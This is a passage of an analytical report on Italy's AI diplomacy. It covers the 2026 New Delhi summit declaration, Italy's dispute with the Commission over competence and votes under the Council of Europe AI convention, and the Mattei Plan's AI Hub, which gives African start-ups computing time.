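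### New Delhi, February 2026

In New Delhi, Urso again took Meloni's place. Decode39's *Italy's industry minister heads to India for AI summit* announced that he would represent her, and the Embassy of Italy in New Delhi's *Hon'ble Minister of Industry and Research, Adolfo Urso, participation in the AI* (2026) confirms that he led the delegation on her behalf. Benanti, the friar who advises Butti, also went. Diego Brasioli, a senior foreign ministry diplomat, spoke for Italy at the closing session of the summit's working groups, and the embassy's deputy head attended the GPAI ministerial meeting.

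In the ministerial session, Urso called for international cooperation on global governance mechanisms and guidelines that would leave nobody behind. He presented Italy as the first European country with a comprehensive AI law, and listed its supercomputers, its bid to host one of the large computing centres the Commission is promoting, and its work with African start-ups. He said less about what the global mechanisms should do. The delegation also secured a non-binding letter of intent between Italy, India and Kenya on AI in Africa.

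The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists Italy among the 87 countries that endorsed the declaration, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Official Indian counts vary by date, from 88 endorsers in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) to 91 in Vikaspedia's later *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

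The United States and Britain, which had refused to endorse the Paris declaration, endorsed this one, as did China, Russia and Iran. They gave up very little, because the governments mostly "take note of" or "recognize" various charters, platforms and playbooks. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety". The governments also noted some voluntary guiding principles for retraining workers. Italy endorsed a detailed statement about dangerous models with 26 other countries in 2024 and a far vaguer one with more than 80 others in 2026. Meloni wants rules that are both global and effective, but governments at these summits tended to accept less of one to get more of the other.

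### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe adopted its convention on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. They must also assess risks and give people a way to seek redress. The EU signed on 5 September 2024. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

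Italy will not be a party to the convention and has no signature or vote of its own. Once the convention is in force, Italy will still have to respect it as part of EU law, because the EU's international agreements bind its member states.

The treaty needs five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe members, and then a wait of at least three months before it enters into force, according to Kris Yotam wiki's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, so the EU's ratification did not bring it into force. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, and its 27 states are staying out, so the three member ratifications must come from the other 19 members. The convention had 21 signatories on 15 June 2026, when Albania signed, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* at that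 point showed the EU's ratification but no date of entry into force. Albania, Armenia, Iceland and others had signed without ratifying. For the treaty to apply by 1 December, the fifth ratification would have had to come by the end of August.

### Who is entitled to join

The Commission argued that the AI convention falls under the EU's exclusive competence, meaning that only the EU may act in that field. In fields where the EU and its members may both act, both can usually join a treaty.

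The Commission's reasoning, set out in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)265*, starts from Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under that article, only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. The AI Act lays down such rules and mostly leaves member states no room to set different ones. The convention covers largely the same people, systems and obligations. Where it goes further, the Commission pointed to EU laws on discrimination, personal data, political advertising and defective products. It concluded that only the EU should join, because member states' own commitments under the convention could interfere with all of these laws.

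Italy set out its objections on 28 July 2025, when all 27 governments voted in the Council of the European Union (the EU body of national ministers, which is separate from the Council of Europe) to ask the European Parliament for its consent. An Italian statement is annexed to the notice of the result, the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Italy welcomed the convention but gave two reasons, both from the AI Act, for treating competence as shared: member states keep their powers over national security, and the act needs domestic legislation before it can work fully.

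The security argument is weak because the convention excludes activities that protect national security interests. Italy does have power in that field, but the treaty mostly does not cover it. The Commission had also accepted that it should take no position on national security in meetings under the convention.

The argument from domestic legislation is better, though a precedent counts against it. Member states often have to pass laws to make EU rules work, for instance to name authorities and set fines, but the rules are still EU rules. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Union alone could conclude the Marrakesh Treaty, on access to books for blind people, because EU rules already covered most of the area, even though they left member states some discretion.

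Italy could have put more emphasis on the convention's breadth. The convention covers courts, public administration and the democratic process, where national law still sets many of the rules. The Commission claimed only that the convention and the AI Act coincide "to a large extent". A court would probably still side with the Commission, but Italy had a stronger case than its two examples suggest.

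### How many votes

The rest of the Italian statement is about power in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the convention. It will consider amendments and recommend how to interpret the treaty. The EU wants 27 votes there, one for each member state. Italy asked that, if the EU fails to get them, the Commission propose letting member states join the convention alongside the EU.

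The EU's share of the vote depends heavily on whether it has 27 votes or one. If the treaty came to cover all 46 members of the Council of Europe and nobody else joined, the parties would be the EU and the 19 states outside it. With 27 votes, the EU would hold 27 of 46, or 59%. With a single vote, it would hold 1 of 20, or 5%, the same as Andorra or San Marino. Countries from outside Europe would barely change these shares. If all 21 signatories as of June 2026 ratified, the EU would have either 27 of 47 votes or 1 of 21.

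These numbers support Italy's worry, but they also show why other parties might refuse the EU's request for 27 votes. With that many, the EU could outvote everyone else combined on any question decided by simple majority. Many treaties give a body like the EU one vote for each of its member states that is a party. Under that rule the EU would have no votes here, because none of its member states has joined. It is asking other governments to count them anyway. The parties must adopt the rules of procedure by consensus, so a single government could block the request.

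The Commission's proposal already included the fallback that Italy later asked for. It provided that, without the 27 votes, the Commission should seek to empower the member states to join the treaty too, while keeping the EU's competence exclusive. Italy and the Commission still disagree about whether Italy needs the EU's permission to join. If competence were shared, Italy could claim a place in the treaty regardless of the votes. Under the Commission's version, Italy needs an authorisation that the EU would grant for this treaty only. The Commission left the division of powers open for future AI agreements, which may explain why Italy wanted its view on record even though it voted yes.

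Italy said it "will assess the situation" if the EU gets neither the votes nor the authorisation for its members. It did not say what it would do, and Italy's options have narrowed since the EU ratified the treaty without knowing how many votes it would have. The number was still undecided in June 2026. The parties have twelve months from the treaty's entry into force to adopt the rules of procedure, so even if the treaty had taken effect on 1 December, they could leave this undecided until late 2027.

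## AI partnerships with Africa under the Mattei Plan

MIMIT and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) use the AI Hub for Sustainable Development to give African start-ups computing time and introduce them to European companies and investors. By June 2026, 130 firms had used the Hub's computing resources. The programme is small by AI industry standards, and its organisers have published much more about what they offer than about what firms have achieved with it.

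### From design to launch

The G7 leaders endorsed the Hub in June 2024, nine months after Meloni promised at the UN to cooperate with Africa as an equal. In July the Italian G7 presidency and UNDP released a first design report, which UNDP (2024) described as initial suggestions combined with feedback from people working on AI in Africa. The designers focused on data, green computing power and skilled people, and the Hub later added trust and financing.

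That summer UNDP ran a pilot for start-ups in nine countries. A committee drawn from several sectors judged the entries, according to UNDP's call for applications. *Bringing Africa's AI Innovators to Boulder*, by UNA Boulder, a Colorado chapter of the United Nations Association, reports over 300 applications and lists twelve finalists.

Decode39's *New Italy’s AI hub drives sustainable growth in Africa* reported that the Italian government then approved the Hub with a budget of €5 million a year from reserve funds in the state budget. The Mattei Plan as a whole is worth €5 billion, according to UNDP's *The G7 endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development officially opens in Rome* (2025), so a year of the Hub costs about a thousandth of it. Split equally among the Hub's 18 partner countries, the budget would give each about €280,000 a year, which might pay for a small team but would not pay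 for a data centre.

The Hub opened with 14 partner countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gabon, Rwanda and Zambia joined later, and the Italian Embassy in Nairobi now lists 18. The Hub works in the Mattei Plan's six sectors: energy, agriculture, health, water, education and training, and infrastructure.

Eva Spina, who heads MIMIT's digital department, chairs the Hub's executive steering group, and Keyzom Ngodup Massally of UNDP directs the Hub. In the Italian Embassy in Nairobi's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026), the organisers credit Africa with leadership in the Hub's design and steering group but name no African member of the group.

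### What Microsoft and the Commission promised

Urso opened the Hub in Rome on 20 June 2025, and the organisers announced 25 partnerships. UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025) describes several kinds of partnership. Some companies joined a training programme as partners, others contributed to a report on Africa's shortage of computing power, and others signed agreements with one another. For example, the Italian software group Engineering announced in *Our AI solutions and our commitment to research* (2025) that it had signed a memorandum with Egabi, an Egyptian company, on digital technology for health care and pharmaceuticals.

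On the same day, Meloni and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced two further agreements at a summit on the Mattei Plan: an administrative arrangement with the Commission and a deal between MIMIT and Microsoft. UNDP said the agreements committed "significant resources".

In a joint press release reproduced by the European Business Council for Africa, the Commission and Italy gave funding figures for several projects, including €109 million for sustainable farming and €37 million for an undersea cable, but not for the Hub. The Commission joined the Hub's governing board and pointed to its other AI work with African partners, including cooperation with European supercomputing centres. Microsoft announced a "commitment to support" the Hub.

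Domyn (2025), an Italian AI company working with Microsoft on the project, was a little more specific, saying it would make its language models available to African innovators. The two companies' software would also support a chatbot that directs people to courses, computing resources and help. But the partners committed only to "explore" much of this, and none of the three announcements specifies an amount, a deadline or any obligation on the Italian side.

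By March 2026 the AI Hub had allocated $3 million in cloud credits from Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to the Italian Embassy in Nairobi's *From Turin, the AI Hub Ignites Africa-Europe AI Collaboration and Matchmaking* (2026). Shared equally among 130 firms, that would be about $23,000 each.

### How firms get in and what they receive

Most firms enter through the Compute Accelerator Programme, a six-month course. UN Innovation Network's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025) offered 20 places to companies that had proved themselves in the market and needed computing power immediately, and another 100 to younger companies with potential but little technical readiness. Both groups would get processor time or cloud credits, technical mentors, help with talent and introductions to foreign partners.

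*Kenya, Italy hand 120 African startups keys to AI revolution* (Orwongo, 2026) reports that the programme chose 120 ventures from more than 300 applications and ran from November 2025 to April 2026. The acceptance rate was therefore below 40%. The organisers now refer to 130 firms.

A second programme supports companies that build data centres, cloud services, and energy or payment systems. It helps them with business plans, government contacts and the search for seed capital (UN Innovation Network, *AI Infrastructure Builders Application*, 2025). In May 2026 the Hub added Cyber4Africa, which provides security assessments and training.

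The Hub's best-known figure is 1.5 million hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. The hours come from Cineca, the Italian consortium that runs the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna. They equal about 171 GPUs running nonstop for a year, but the Italian Embassy in New Delhi describes them as spread over three years, which would equal about 57 GPUs running nonstop for that period. If 130 firms shared the hours equally, each would get about 11,500, or a little more than one GPU for a year.

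EuroHPC JU, the European body that co-funds the machines, expects the whole Bologna site to offer more than 20,000 GPUs. At full capacity, the site could supply the Hub's three-year allocation in just over three days. A year on one GPU is useful to a start-up that could not otherwise afford to train a model, especially for speech software in a single language, but it is far too little to build a large general-purpose model.

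It is also unclear how many of the hours firms have used. In February 2026 Vincenzo Del Monaco, the Italian ambassador to Kenya, described them as already distributed. A month later the Hub's organisers said they had "mobilized" them and that more than 50 start-ups were running live workloads. By June all 130 had used Leonardo or the cloud services, according to UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026). An allocation is only an upper limit on use, and a firm that ran one short test would count as having had access.

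### One company's progress

Crane AI Labs, a Ugandan company that makes voice software for African languages, is the clearest case of a firm using the Hub to build something. Uganda is not one of the 18 partner countries, so the 2024 pilot would have excluded the company, but the Hub has since opened its services to innovators across the continent.

Crane used computing time on Leonardo to train a model that reads text aloud in Luganda, a major Ugandan language, and can imitate a voice that was not in its training data. The Italian Embassy in Nairobi's *India, Italy and Africa unite to bring voice AI* (2026) reports that the company trained the model entirely on Cineca's processors. Crane's developers valued long, uninterrupted access more than commercial cloud credits: "Cloud credits let you experiment. CINECA lets you build." Crane also released its voice software under an open licence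 and compressed it to run offline on a phone.

In May 2026 the partners demonstrated the technology at Gitex Kenya, a trade fair in Nairobi. The phone software worked offline in Swahili and Luganda and used Swahili speech models from the Kenyan company MsingiAI. The intended users are small-scale farmers who want market prices, advice or financial services in their own language. At the time, the farm-technology companies Hello Tractor and Shamba Records were still preparing pilots, and the partners were still discussing a project with Equity Bank.

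Crane signed two agreements in Bologna the following month. One, with IRIS Africa, concerns local-language AI. The other is with Twist, a company backed by an Italian private-equity fund. Twist expressed interest in providing refurbished phones and laptops. The Hub's support led to a working model, a public demonstration and possible suppliers of devices. The organisers have not reported how many farmers use the software or whether it has raised their incomes.

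Other companies have more users, but it is harder to credit the Hub with their reach. DeepLeaf, a Moroccan company that identifies crop diseases from photographs, reaches around five million farmers in eight countries, according to its founder, El Mahdi Aboulmanadel. But We Are Tech Africa's *Aboulmanadel El Mahdi uses AI to improve crop surveillance* dates the company to 2023, two years before the Hub opened. Chestify AI Labs has screened nearly 50,000 patients with software that helps to read chest X-rays. UNDP includes this figure in its account of the Hub's first cohort but does not say how many of the patients were screened after Chestify joined.

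The Hub could measure its effect fairly cheaply. The accelerator turned away at least 180 applicants, some of which must have come close to selection. If accepted firms later had more customers, staff or investment than those that narrowly missed out, the Hub would have good evidence that it had helped. The growth of accepted firms alone is much weaker evidence, since the judges were looking for companies likely to grow.

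### Letters, funds and forecasts

The letter of intent that Italy, India and Kenya signed in New Delhi in February 2026 resulted from a forum in Nairobi the week before. The signatories were MIMIT with the AI Hub, India's EkStep Foundation and a directorate of Kenya's digital ministry. EkStep, a non-profit that develops open-source technology, supplies software that links speech recognition, language models and synthetic voices. Italy supplies computing time, while African companies provide the language models and bring the product to users.

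The partners agreed to set up a working group to guide the first 15 uses of AI, according to the Italian Embassy in Nairobi's *Italy, India, and Kenya strengthen collaboration on Artificial Intelligence*. They hoped to launch all 15 as early as 2026, iAfrica reported, and to contribute to a total of 100 such projects by 2030. In the first three months, the letter's most visible product was the voice demonstration in Nairobi, which was quick for a non-binding text but far short of 15 projects in use.

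At the Nairobi forum, the Harmonic Innovation Group, an Italian company, announced the "activation" of a venture fund for African start-ups with an initial €50 million. A week later, iAfrica reported that the fund's launch was still two or three months away. The fund is private investment and its managers will want a return, so the €50 million should not be counted as aid alongside the Italian government's €5 million a year.

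The AI 10 Billion Initiative, which UNDP, the Hub and the African Development Bank began designing in Nairobi, has the largest target. The three organizations hope to raise up to $10 billion and create up to 45 million jobs by 2035, or about $220 a job. That forecast is very hard to believe unless the money attracts a great deal of other investment or each job costs remarkably little to create.

Urso also said at the forum that a partnership using satellite data for Kenyan agriculture was already "generating tangible industrial impacts". But in the same press release, the organisers announced the partnership as new and described the data it would create in the future tense.

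The Bologna agreements of June 2026 were more specific, though most of them still concerned future work. The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI Hub for Sustainable Development* (2026) presented the seven agreements as a concrete step in cooperation between Africa and Europe. Three involved IRIS Africa and two involved Twist. In the sixth, Fondazione Edmund Mach, an Italian agricultural research institute, agreed to help validate DeepLeaf's models scientifically. The seventh was between two education partners, Apodissi/Afrigene and Armstrong EdTech. The Mach agreement may prove the most useful, because an outside institute will help test whether DeepLeaf's product works.

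### How equal the partnership is

Urso calls the Hub a "partnership of equals". But at the Italy–Africa summit in Rome in January 2024, Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the African Union Commission, told Meloni that African leaders would have liked her to consult them before presenting the Mattei Plan.

Italy and UNDP can reply that they designed the Hub differently. They collected African views in 2024, before it opened, and Robert Opp, then its interim director, said African priorities were shaping every aspect of its programmes. Faki's successor, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, welcomed Italy's commitment to an "equitable partnership" when he met Meloni in June 2025, according to the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AUC Chairperson in Rome for the high level summit on Mattei Plan* (2025). Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said in Nairobi that the relationship was moving from traditional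 aid towards building economic capacity together.

These statements come from diplomats, who have reason to be polite, as do start-up founders who receive free computing time. Aboulmanadel's praise was more specific, however. He said that the Turin event in March had offered practical introductions to Italian industry and "not just announcements". Mdlokovana (2026), an Africa specialist at a consultancy, saw grounds for "cautious optimism" in an opinion article for the Cape Argus. The computing grants for local-language and climate projects suggested to Mdlokovana that the organisers understood the need to adapt technology to African conditions.

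Ownership of the computers is a harder problem. UNDP's *Africa’s AI Moment* warns that if Africa does not own the foundations of its digital economy, it will "continually pay rent to those who do". Yet the Hub's computing comes from a supercomputer in Bologna and two American cloud companies. A start-up that builds its product on one company's cloud may have to pay full price there once its credits run out. *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* describes a different approach, in which the British and Canadian governments are backing a computing centre at the University of Cape Town, where the machines will be in Africa.

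The Hub's partners describe their arrangement as temporary, with models trained on European supercomputers now and deployed on African ones later. The Africa Compute Fund, one of the firms in the Hub's programmes, is developing a service to host African models and charge for their use. Crane's software also needs no foreign cloud after training, because it runs on a phone. This approach doesn't work for products too large for a phone, and Crane will again need a large computer to train the next version.

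The Hub's small scale limits what it can change. Only about 0.2% of the world's AI computing power is in Africa, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap*. Kgothatso Meka, an African investor, argues in *Africa Is Not Ready for the AI Era* that the continent should measure its progress against the leading AI countries, not its own past. By that standard, 57 GPUs is a negligible contribution, although it would be reasonable to judge the Hub's support for small companies by what those companies build.

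In June 2025 Urso promised to support around 500,000 African start-ups within three years. By March 2026 the Hub had much lower targets for 2028, with more than 15,000 start-ups "engaged" and more than 200 innovators given access to infrastructure. The second target is within reach, as 130 innovators have already been served.

Italy also has its own interests in the wider plan. Italy News Online's *Meloni co-chairs Rome Summit on Mattei Plan* describes tackling the root causes of illegal migration as one of the plan's aims. The Africa-EU Energy Partnership's *The Mattei Plan for Africa and Global Gateway* reports that energy links were a major subject of the same 2025 summit. When Meloni met Microsoft's president in October 2024, her office presented the company's new data centres in Italy as a way to make the country a Mediterranean digital hub, in line with the Mattei Plan (Italian government's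 *President Meloni meets with Microsoft President Brad Smith* (2024)). African firms could become customers of those centres.

The government openly expects to benefit from the partnership. A partnership can benefit both sides without being equal, because equality depends on who makes the decisions. Italy provides the budget, an Italian official chairs the steering group, and the most valuable resource, computing power, is in Bologna. African governments and founders have influenced what the Hub offers, but its organisers have not shown that these participants could overrule Italy on spending or the allocation of computing time.
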